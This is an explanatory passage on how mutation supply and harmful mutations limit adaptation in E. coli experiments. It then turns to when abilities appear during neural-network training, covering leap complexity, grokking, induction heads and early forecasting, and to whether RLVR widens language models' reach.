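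With free recombination and very long genomes, the capacity is about 0.115/u², or 115,000 bits at the same mutation rate. No individual has a perfect genome. Under Watkins's formulas, about 69% of the sites in a million-site genome match the ideal, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each site holds only a tenth of a bit, which adds up to about 100,000 bits across the genome.

Recombination makes this possible because it keeps producing individuals with unusually many errors, and discarding them removes many errors at once. Yudkowsky overlooked this effect when he estimated one death per mutation. The population needs only about 1/(4u) individuals, or 250 here. An asexual population would need a number that grows exponentially with 1/u, which is infeasibly large at this mutation rate.

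The result is an upper limit under the favourable assumptions that every site contributes separately to fitness and that each site in a child can come from a different parent. Simulations with two parents per child gave somewhat lower capacities. Watkins accepts that the parts of a genome that must be exactly right still face Eigen's limit, and he does not know whether organisms evolve codes spread so thinly over so many sites.

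### Competition among useful mutations

Asexual populations also lose useful mutations through clonal interference, the competition between lineages that helped delay citrate use in the Michigan bacteria. Philip Gerrish and Lenski analysed it in 1998, focusing on strong mutations that displace weaker ones. Desai, Fisher and Murray object in *The speed of evolution and maintenance of variation in asexual populations* (2007) that such models let mutations take over only one at a time. In a large population, a lineage can acquire a second and third useful mutation while still rare.

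Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, worked out the consequences for a population in which every useful mutation has the same advantage. Write s for that advantage and U_b for the rate of useful mutations per genome. When useful mutations are rare, each spreads before the next becomes established, and fitness rises per generation by

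N·U_b·s².

Ten times as much mutation then gives ten times the speed. This holds while N·U_b is well below 1/ln(N·s). In larger populations or at higher mutation rates, many useful mutations spread at the same time, and the speed is about

2s²·ln(N·s) / ln²(s/U_b).

In a population of ten million cells, with one useful mutation per 100,000 births and a 1% advantage from each, fitness rises by 1% about every 200 generations. Because of the logarithms, ten times as much mutation would make adaptation only 2.25 times as fast, and ten times as many cells would make it only 1.2 times as fast. If useful mutations didn't compete, the original population would adapt about 200 times as fast.

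Most of the waste occurs because the mutations arise in cells that are not among the fittest. In this example, the fittest cells are about three useful mutations ahead of the average. A new 1% mutation in an average cell still leaves it far behind them, so its line almost always dies out. The population's future depends on mutations in the few fittest cells, and a higher mutation rate only shortens the wait for the next such mutation.

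The model leaves out harmful mutations and assumes that the effects of useful ones add up. Many routes to a new trait are more complicated than this, so the model may make adaptation look easier than it is.

### Harmful mutations that spread with useful ones

In an asexual population, a useful mutation spreads together with the rest of the genome it arose in, so it can carry harmful mutations to every member of the population. Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, calculated how harmful these passenger mutations can be.

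Selection takes about 1/s generations to remove a mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s. If the line that will take over the population is determined sooner than that, the mutation has a good chance of spreading. In the example with ten million cells, the winning line is determined in about 690 generations, so mutations that reduce fitness by less than about 0.14% accumulate almost as if they were harmless. Under drift alone, the threshold would be one part in 20 million, so adaptation raises it nearly 30,000-fold.

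Mutations that are more harmful rarely spread to the whole population, but they can still slow adaptation by making useful mutations in the same cells less likely to spread. By Good and Desai's formulas, the mutations that slow adaptation most in this example reduce fitness by about 0.5%. They spread at only about 3% of the rate of harmless ones. Milder mutations reduce fitness too little to matter, and selection removes more severe ones before many useful mutations arise alongside them. Where useful mutations are rare, the harmful mutations that slow adaptation most reduce fitness by as much as a useful mutation increases it.

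Larger populations are usually better at removing harmful mutations, but this can reverse when they adapt quickly. While useful mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time, they take over more often in a larger population. A larger number of harmful mutations therefore spread along with them, and these do more harm on average.

Good and Desai treat harmful mutations as a small correction to the speed of adaptation. Their simulations matched the formulas well in large populations, even when harmful mutations were much more common than useful ones. In simulations by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2011), reported in *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, adaptation was also slowest when harmful mutations had intermediate effects on fitness. In those simulations, harmful mutations reduced fitness substantially only when lines were collecting several useful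 mutations at once.

### Raising the mutation rate in the laboratory

In 1999, Arjan de Visser and colleagues tested whether extra mutation brings diminishing returns. They compared *E. coli* populations of different sizes and mutation rates, including strains without the repair gene *mutS*, which mutate about 30 times as often as normal. Some founders were already well adapted to the conditions. Extra mutation clearly sped up adaptation only in populations that were small or already well adapted. Both results fit the theory, since a small population produces few useful mutations and a well-adapted one has fewer still available.

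Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, followed eight populations of each of four K-12 strains for about 3,000 generations. Estimated mutation rates ranged from 0.00034 to 0.036 per genome per generation. They used maximum growth rate as a stand-in for fitness and measured each population's gain over its own ancestor.

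| Mutation rate, relative to normal | Average gain by generation 1,000 | Average gain by generation 3,000 | Mutations in more than half the population at generation 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (−0.01) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 139 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 68 |

The strain with the highest mutation rate was ahead after 1,000 generations but made almost no further progress on average. The final gains have standard errors of about 0.2, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 means little. The histories of the separate populations are stronger evidence, because several with the highest mutation rate gained fitness and then lost it, and three ended up close to where they started.

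The ordinary mutation load cannot explain this loss of fitness. Even if every mutation were harmful, a mutation rate of 0.036 would reduce average fitness by only about 3.5%. Sprouffske and colleagues tried several models, and none predicted so large a loss. Harmful passenger mutations seem a plausible cause, given how many mutations spread in these populations, but nobody measured their separate effects.

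The comparison has other weaknesses. The strain with 22 times the normal mutation rate began with much lower fitness than the others, so it may have had more room to improve. The most mutable strain already contained dozens of variants before the researchers divided it into eight populations, so those populations were not fully independent. The normal strain's slow start is also unexplained, since the researchers estimated that even the slowest population should have waited only about 44 generations for a useful mutation to become established.

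To observe mutation with as little selection as possible, researchers use mutation-accumulation lines. They repeatedly pick one colony, which grew from a single cell, and use it to start the next. Any mutation in that cell survives unless it stops the cell from forming a colony. Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues kept three such lines for each of 13 *E. coli* strains (*Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, 2025). The normal strain gained an average of 1.3 single-letter changes in its genes over about 1,700 generations. The most mutable strain, which lacked two repair genes, gained nearly 1,500 over about 1,460 generations, about one per generation. In the mutable strains, changes that altered proteins were about as common as expected without selection, so selection had removed few of them.

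Shibai and colleagues also tested how quickly these strains became resistant to antibiotics. They used five drugs, with four populations for each combination of strain and drug, for a total of 260 populations. Every day for nine days, or about 70 generations, they transferred cells from the highest drug concentration at which the population still grew well. Resistance generally rose faster in strains with higher mutation rates, but the most mutable strain often adapted more slowly than the strains with the next-highest rates. This slowdown was statistically clear for only two of the five drugs, chloramphenicol and trimethoprim.

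This result does not clearly show that harmful mutations accumulated and slowed growth. The most mutable strain grew poorly from the start, and the researchers cannot tell whether harmful mutations or the loss of both repair genes itself slowed it. Its growth rate also changed little over the nine days, although the researchers expected about 70 new mutations in that time.

The benefit of extra mutation also depended on the drug. In the researchers' model, most cells can still multiply and acquire further mutations when the concentration of chloramphenicol or trimethoprim doubles. Doubling the concentration of the other drugs stops far more cells from multiplying, which leaves fewer cells in which extra mutations can arise. Higher mutation rates did not significantly speed up adaptation to amikacin, one of those other drugs.

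### Populations that became hypermutators

Mutation rates can also rise on their own. If a cell loses a repair gene, its descendants produce more mutations of every kind. When one of those mutations is useful enough to spread through the population, the broken repair gene spreads with it. Three of the twelve Michigan populations became hypermutators in this way within their first 10,000 generations, with mutation rates about 100 times higher than before.

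Populations whose mutation rates had risen about a hundredfold did not gain fitness anywhere near a hundred times faster. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) found that fitness was still rising after 60,000 generations and that average fitness differed only slightly among the twelve populations. Differences in mutation rate explained only part of this variation. The theory of competing mutations predicts that, in large asexual populations, fitness gains will increase less than proportionally with mutation rate.

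Much of the damage was hidden because the daily routine never required the damaged functions. In 2014 Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx grew bacteria from generation 50,000 on many foods other than glucose. Growth had declined on significantly more of these foods in the populations with high mutation rates than in the others. The losses were smaller at lower temperatures, which suggests that many mutations had made enzymes less stable. A population can therefore keep improving on the task it is selected for while losing abilities that a later trait might need.

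Mutation rates that have risen can also fall again. In one Michigan population, a mutation in the repair gene *mutT* raised the mutation rate about 150-fold, and two lineages later acquired separate mutations in another repair gene, *mutY*, that cut the rate by 40 to 60% (Wielgoss and colleagues, 2013). *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) also describes mutations that raised and lowered mutation rates across the experiment. In the eight populations of Sprouffske and colleagues' most mutable strain, the rate fell to 18% of its starting value on average, though all eight may have inherited some of the responsible variants from their founder.

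The timing makes sense if the benefit of extra mutation shrinks as a population adapts. Sprouffske and colleagues cite a rate of about 0.061 mutations per genome for a *mutT* hypermutator from *E. coli* B. If a third of those were harmful, halving the rate would eventually raise average fitness by about 1%. That benefit could hardly compete with the gains of 4 or 5% typical early in the Michigan experiment, but it could compete with the gains of around 1% typical by generation 29,000.

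A lower mutation rate also brings its benefit slowly, as the lineage loses the harmful mutations it has accumulated, while a hypermutator benefits as soon as it finds a useful mutation. The University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* describes this as a built-in bias toward higher rates in asexual populations. Under severe stress, mutation rates can rise and fall again quickly. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that hypermutation arose repeatedly in *E. coli* as researchers raised the concentration of ethanol, and that mutation rates fell rapidly once the cells had adapted.

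Mutation rates do not fall to zero, partly because the advantage of further reductions eventually becomes too small for selection to overcome random drift (*Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*).

### When supply limits the rate and when damage does

The supply of mutations limits the rate when useful mutations are too rare to compete with each other. In a population of a million cells, where a useful mutation gives a 5% advantage, this means far fewer than one useful mutation every 11 generations. The earlier example of a one-step trait was in this range because it had one useful mutation every 100 generations. A mutation rate ten times higher would therefore make that trait arise about ten times sooner.

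Extra mutation helps even more when a trait needs two mutations. By the valley-crossing formulas, raising the mutation rate tenfold shortens the wait about 32-fold if the first mutation is neutral and 100-fold if it is harmful. A hypermutator might therefore evolve such a trait much sooner even if its overall fitness hardly rises faster. These figures assume the higher rate does not damage the rest of the genome.

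A rough calculation shows the mutation rate above which harmful mutations outweigh the added supply of useful ones. Suppose useful mutations make up a fixed share of all mutations and can succeed only in cells with no harmful ones. The number of successes is then proportional to U·e^(−U/s), where U is again the number of harmful mutations per genome and s is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness. This is highest when U equals s. If each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 2%, the best rate is 0.02 harmful mutations per genome. A rate ten times lower gives about a quarter as many successes, a rate five times higher gives about 9%, and a rate ten times higher gives only 0.1%.

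The calculation overstates the effect of mildly harmful mutations, which can spread alongside a strongly useful one, and it ignores competition between mutations. Still, it places normal *E. coli*, with at most about 0.001 harmful mutations per genome, well below the point where damage dominates. The hypermutators are near or past that point, depending on what share of their mutations are harmful.

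Harmful mutations also take time to accumulate. Those that reduce fitness by 2% come into balance with selection over roughly 50 generations, but those that reduce it by 0.1% need about 1,000, and mutations carried along with beneficial ones can keep accumulating after that. The best mutation rate for reaching a trait within a few hundred generations can therefore be too high for a trait that takes several thousand.

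## When do new abilities appear during gradient training?

Although each SGD step follows the slope of the loss, a network's measured score often hardly moves for a long time before the network quickly gains an ability. The length of this plateau depends largely on whether the network can learn the task one piece at a time.

### Leap complexity

The clearest theory deals with artificial tasks. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider a network that receives d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and has to compute a function that depends on only a few of them. Nothing tells the network which ones matter. Two of their examples use the same four inputs:

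f₁ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

f₂ = z₁z₂z₃z₄

Someone who knows three of the inputs in f₂ still has only an even chance of guessing the product, so a network gains nothing by using only some of the inputs. In f₁, z₁ alone predicts part of the answer. Once the network uses z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ useful, and so on up to z₄. Functions like f₁ are called staircases.

A function's leap complexity is the largest number of new inputs that any one product brings in when we build the function as a sum of products, adding them one at a time in the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for f₁ and 4 for f₂. It is also 4 for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, because the second product adds two new inputs and the third adds four.

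Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) SGD steps to learn, or about d steps if L is 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Function | Leap | Steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| Product of eight inputs | 8 | d⁷ | 100 trillion |
| The same, plus the product of the first four | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
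| Full staircase up to eight inputs | 1 | d | 100 |

The constants could easily raise the 100 to several hundred, but they would not eliminate a difference this large. One intermediate product cuts the wait for the eight-input function by a factor of 100 million. Rewards for simpler functions had a similar role in Avida, where EQU never evolved without them.

The plateau occurs because the early signal is weak. At the start, the network's weight on each of the d inputs is random, with a size of about 1/√d. The signal for using one input in a product of k depends on how much the network already uses the other k − 1, so its strength is about 1/d^((k−1)/2). For f₂ with 100 inputs, that is 1/1,000. Detecting a signal of strength g among random noise takes roughly 1/g² examples, or about a million here, which matches the conjectured number of steps.

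Progress then accelerates, because larger weights produce a stronger signal. In a simplified version of f₂ without noise, each of the four relevant weights, m, grows at a rate proportional to m³. Growth from 0.1 to 0.2 takes about three quarters of the time needed to get from 0.1 to 1. At 0.2, the product of the four weights is only 0.0016, so the error has barely changed.

This pattern can repeat when a function has several products. The network learns the easiest product, the error drops, and a new plateau begins while the network finds the inputs for the next one. On each plateau, the parameters lie near a saddle point, where the slope is almost zero but some directions still lead downhill. A leap is therefore easier to cross than a fitness valley with harmful intermediates, because some of the network's units have a slight slope in the right direction from the start.

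The conjecture covers ordinary fully connected networks that see a fresh example at every step, but the proof is much narrower. Abbe and colleagues prove their result for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs. They train the first layer before the second, limit the size of the weights, and use functions in which each product contains the previous one and adds at least two inputs. Their experiments with ordinary SGD show the expected plateaus, which become clearer as d rises from 50 to 400. This supports the general picture but does not establish the exact exponent. Reusing examples might also shorten the plateaus.

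In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tested a related prediction on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had to find several hidden bits and report whether their sum was odd or even, with no credit for finding only some of them. Dong first trained some networks on easier versions of the task, so that they already used some of the bits. When three bits were missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-bit task, 6,225 for a four-bit task and 5,412 for a five-bit task. The uncertainty is large, but the wait seems to depend on how many parts are missing rather than on the size of the finished mechanism.

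In another of Dong's tasks, networks had to add up a chosen number of earlier tokens. The median wait rose from 300 steps for two tokens to 1,738 for three, but fell to 1,175 for four and 938 for five. With three or more tokens, the networks found an algebraic shortcut that required attention to only two positions. A leap calculated for the intended solution is therefore a poor predictor of the wait if the data allow an easier solution.

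### A link to evolution

Abbe and colleagues compare SGD with correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithms. A CSQ algorithm proposes a function and receives only a noisy estimate of its average correlation with the target, rather than individual examples. For functions of ±1 inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove that the complexity of learning from such queries grows at least like d^L. With 100 inputs, there are about 3.9 million products of four, and no two are correlated, so a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. The bound does not strictly apply to SGD on single examples, but it makes the conjectured slowness much more plausible.

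The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of evolution in which a genome determines how an organism responds to its conditions, and fitness is the average correlation between its responses and the ideal ones. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the functions that can evolve in this model with feasible population sizes and numbers of generations are exactly those that CSQ algorithms can learn efficiently. Both evolution in this model and CSQ learning rely on average scores that don't identify specific errors.

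The equivalence is coarse. It ignores differences as large as that between d and d³, and it allows mutation to follow any efficient procedure, including ones no real genome uses. But it does give a formal reason why partial rewards matter so much in both fields.

### Grokking and induction heads

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described a different kind of delay, which they named grokking. They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and withheld some of the entries for testing. In their best-known example, the network got almost all the training entries right within about 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do equally well on the withheld entries.

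Grokking differs from the plateaus that leap complexity describes. The network's training score is already nearly perfect, and only its improvement on unseen questions is delayed. Grokking also requires repeated use of the same examples, whereas Abbe and colleagues use a new one at every step.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what happens inside such a network during the delay. Their transformer, which learned addition modulo 113, memorized the training answers in about 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 or so, it built a general method based on sines and cosines while still relying on the memorized answers. It then lost the memorized answers, and accuracy on new questions rose sharply before step 14,000. The structure behind the new ability had therefore been forming for thousands of steps before that rise.

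Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked for an internal measure that changes before the jump. Spectral entropy describes how evenly a network's activity spreads across the available directions, from 0 for a single direction to 1 for an even spread. In all ten runs, it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, by an average of 1,020 steps. Interfering with this fall while keeping the overall size of the parameters on its usual course delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps.

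This is fairly good evidence that the internal reorganization matters, but falling entropy doesn't reliably predict grokking, because entropy also fell in simpler networks without attention and grokking did not follow. Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula that forecasts the time remaining until grokking with an average error of 4.1% and a mean lead of 12,370 steps, but its 95% prediction interval extends 6,000 steps either way.

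Induction heads are the best-studied example of a new ability appearing in language models during training. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines, for each token, which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and "Ada" appears again, the head draws information from the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records what came just before each token.

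Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form in a short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their models. During that window, models also become much better at using earlier text, and the training loss curve has a visible bump. One-layer models cannot form these heads, because one head has to use the output of another in an earlier layer.

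In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured both heads in five models from the Pythia family. After 512 steps, or 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37 and the induction score was 0.019. By the next saved checkpoint, at step 1,000, the induction score had reached 0.93. The previous-token head also appeared first in two generations of OLMo, a separate model family. The order is therefore well supported, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how abruptly the induction score rose.

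### The same ability at different times

The most detailed evidence on how language models vary with random seed comes from the Pythia runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. The models had 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with checkpoints at every power of two up to step 512 and then at every thousandth step.

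The researchers tested four simple abilities with one prompt each: copying a list of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to copy the list, while at smaller sizes only some did. Larger models learned earlier than smaller ones on all four tasks.

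The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because this probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. Relying on single prompts is a weakness, however, because a model could gain an ability at different times on different prompts. In a wider copying test, only seven of the ten largest models solved every prompt, so the point at which a model learns to copy is less definite than the single-prompt results suggest.

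To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of the 16 heads that helped most from the first checkpoint with an ability and transplanted them into the checkpoint before it. This made the earlier checkpoint assign a much higher probability to the right answer, and for some tasks it recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Some of the transplanted patterns were easy to interpret. In the copying task, for example, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy.

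The transplants are strong evidence that the attention patterns were the missing part just before the jump. They don't show that everything else was ready long before, because the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart.

Two artificial tasks had adjustable difficulty. In one, a small transformer saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each depending on whether the sum of a fixed set of the original bits was odd or even. As in f₂, knowing only some of the bits in a set did not help predict the output. The network learned the output bits one at a time, in an order that differed between runs, and each gain coincided with a sudden change in its attention.

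Sets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn, as one might expect from the number of possible sets. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With sets of eight, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention toward the correct bits.

The other task used cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, even though the rule still depended on only three neighbouring cells. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing the network toward the relevant cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps regardless of row length. In both tasks, the network could do the calculation quickly once it had found the relevant inputs.

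Dong's experiments suggest why the time an ability takes to appear varies so much between runs on some tasks. For an easy task, this time varied by only about 7% across 60 runs. For the hardest, the times after an initial delay were close to an exponential distribution, as expected when the ability appears only after one rare random event. Waiting times for mutations follow much the same pattern, but in training the randomness comes from the starting weights and the order of the data.

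### Forecasts from early signs

If previous-token heads come first, they might show when induction is about to appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, differing only in random seed. Induction counted as present when the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. The runs took between 5,650 and 7,400 steps to reach that threshold.

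The order in which runs reached a previous-token score of 0.10 almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training time up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when induction was already appearing.

A high rank correlation can make small differences between runs seem more important than they are. A guess of 6,525 steps for every run would never have been off by more than 875 steps, or 13%. Howe's forecasts were still better, with intervals about 300 steps wide that covered all 15 held-out runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals also covered all ten runs in a wider model and nine of ten in a new language.

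Howe then looked for conditions that would make the method fail. In one language, knowing the previous token was useful even without repetition. Howe made induction impossible in ten runs on that language, and the early sign still appeared in all ten, each time a false alarm. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms.

Halving the learning rate or the batch size also more than doubled the gap between the sign and the ability, so a fixed delay of 975 steps no longer predicted when the ability would appear. Across 80 runs, the sign appeared when about 84% of the time to induction had passed. A forecast based on this proportion succeeded in all five runs of a further test.

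These tests are careful for a small project, and the report includes several failed predictions. But Howe designed and scored all the tests, they concern one ability, and nearly all the evidence for forecasting separate runs comes from two-layer models. Forecasts for grokking did worse. One measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed its confirmation test because it raised false alarms in runs that never generalized.

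Dong used the same early sign to forecast when induction would appear in larger models. Dong set a single constant using five Pythia models, then predicted the timing in six others with a median error of 5%. The constant also fitted one OLMo model. Dong calls this a direct counterexample to the claim that timing is random.

The Pythia test was probably much easier than the 5% figure suggests. In all five models that Howe measured, induction appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. There were no checkpoints between those steps, so Dong had to estimate the exact times by interpolation. A fixed guess of about step 715 would have been within a factor of 1.4 of the true time for any of the five. The six test models came from only four or five sizes of one family, so the test is weak evidence about differences between random seeds.

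The two findings do not conflict. The starting settings do not determine when a particular run will gain an ability, but someone watching the run can estimate the time once an early part of the mechanism has formed. In Howe's runs, most of the random variation had already happened by then, since that early part formed at different times in different runs.

The evidence for the random part is broader, since studies of both small addition networks and Pythia models have found large differences between seeds. Results from several model families support the order of the two heads, but the evidence that forecasts are accurate for separate runs comes mainly from Howe's experiments. Howe deliberately blocked induction in the runs used to check for false alarms, so those runs can't show whether the method would recognize an ordinary model that has everything it needs to learn induction but never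 does, as happened with some small Pythia models.

The ten Pythia runs at each size could provide a better test. Howe's reason for ruling out public checkpoints, that they offer only one run per configuration, doesn't apply to these models. Their checkpoints are too far apart to test induction, so the test would need an ability that appears later and has a known early sign. Most abilities have no known early sign.

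### Data frequency and model size

Abilities also appear sooner when the training data exercise them more often. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) works out this effect exactly for a very simple model. The model places objects at points and represents each relation as a movement from one point to another. If one relation leads from A to B and another from B to C, the model can learn that a third relation, from A to C, is the sum of the two. The test of this ability uses pairs not in the training data.

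In the one-layer version, the error in each part of the solution shrinks as e^(−λt/τ), where t is training time, τ sets the overall pace and λ measures how strongly the training facts constrain that part. Doubling the number of times a separate group of facts appears in each pass halves the time needed to learn that group. Across 16 rules with different amounts of evidence, the median time to learn a rule ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data. In a three-layer version, it ranged only from 1,125 to 1,400, so the same difference in data can have a much smaller effect in a deeper network.

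Repeating the training facts cannot help if they don't determine the answer. Rydel trained some networks on facts that never connected the third relation to the other two. Adding one linking fact raised the three-layer networks' accuracy on unseen cases to 100% within 2,000 passes, compared with 2.6% without it. A small change in the data can make a sudden difference, though these networks are far simpler than a language model.

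Dong varied the share of repeated passages in the training mix for language models. With a 70-million-parameter model, none of 12 runs gained induction when the share was 26% or less, but four of five did at 28%. Among runs that succeeded, raising the share from 30% to 50% cut the time to gain induction from about 1,400 steps to 470. The minimum share fell to about 17% for a model with 410 million parameters. Larger batches did not help when the share was below the minimum.

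These percentages can't be a general requirement, because the original Pythia models learned induction from ordinary text within 1,000 steps, using far larger batches. Dong's controlled experiments suggest that competition from other tasks matters more than a task's share of the data. Diluting a task with random tokens, which offer nothing to learn, did not slow its learning, but diluting it with 24 other copying tasks slowed it sharply and eventually prevented it, because training on those tasks kept moving the parameters in other directions.

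Model size also affects when an ability appears. On a task where the model had to infer labels from a few examples, Dong found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model never succeeded in 143,000 steps. The 160-million model took about 12,400 steps and the 410-million model took 3,933. The 1-billion model was only slightly faster, at 3,822.

One likely reason is that larger models have more attention heads, and each head is another chance to find a useful pattern. In the hardest of Dong's tests, the wait fell at least in proportion to the number of heads, much as a larger population shortens the wait for a rare mutation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also reports that more heads helped on both artificial tasks, provided each head was large enough. Adding layers helped less reliably. On the 16-bit task, one layer was enough, but networks with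 eight or twelve layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps.

### Abrupt gains under a smooth loss

Total training loss usually falls smoothly even when individual abilities appear abruptly, because each ability affects only a small part of the text. Suppose a new ability matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.0005 nats, far too little to notice among the fluctuations between batches.

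Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn many separate skills in this way, roughly in order of how often the text requires them. If the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and each skill removes the same amount of loss wherever it applies, about 5.8% of the removable loss remains after ten skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. If each skill also needs the same number of relevant examples, the tenth takes 100 times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth 10,000 times as long. The total loss then falls along a smooth curve as the model learns progressively rarer skills.

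The Pythia results fit this account because continuing a numbered list, one of the skills Michaud and colleagues had identified, appeared abruptly. The results do not show that all of a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, and some of it may improve gradually. Some abrupt gains are visible in the total loss. Olsson and colleagues could see induction appear there because it helps with so much text.

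## Does reinforcement learning create abilities the model lacked, and how long does it take?

Reinforcement learning scores only a language model's own attempts, so researchers disagree about whether it can produce an ability the model lacked or only makes existing ones more reliable. The dispute centres on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on code.

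### How one update works

Many RLVR projects use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, one update goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. They differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The method calculates each answer's advantage, which is (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
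4. The parameters change so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in the others less probable.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single right answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

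Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts has about a 0.6% chance (1 − 0.9999⁶⁴) of containing a success, so more than 99% of groups give no signal. At a success rate of 10%, almost every group contains at least one success.

An update usually covers many problems, which helps if they share a method. With 48 problems and 16 answers to each, the model makes 768 attempts per update. If each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, a success occurs about once every 13 updates. If the chance is one in a million, it occurs about once every 1,300 updates. The supply of mutations in a population follows the same arithmetic, with births in place of attempts.

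Progress is slow even after the first successes. In a simplified case where only one strategy works and the model uses it with probability p, each update raises p by an amount roughly proportional to p² while p is small. One factor of p arises because the strategy appears in only a fraction p of attempts, and the other because the same reinforcement changes a small probability less than a moderate one. Going from 0.1% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many updates as going from 1% to 10%, whereas a rare beneficial mutation takes about the same time for each tenfold rise. Steady reinforcement can thus produce a long period of little improvement and then a rapid rise, without any sudden change in how the model works.

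### More reliable answers, but no wider reach

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in k samples. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A large k can reveal abilities that a model has but rarely shows.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Each update used eight answers to each of 128 problems. The model was tested on the training problems and on 821 new ones.

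| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 updates. Over the next 300, accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. Meanwhile, the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts slowly fell.

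*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems and the original model solves each in 10% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 then rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in several model families and on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 when it had many attempts. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

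They conclude that the original model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems their model could solve.

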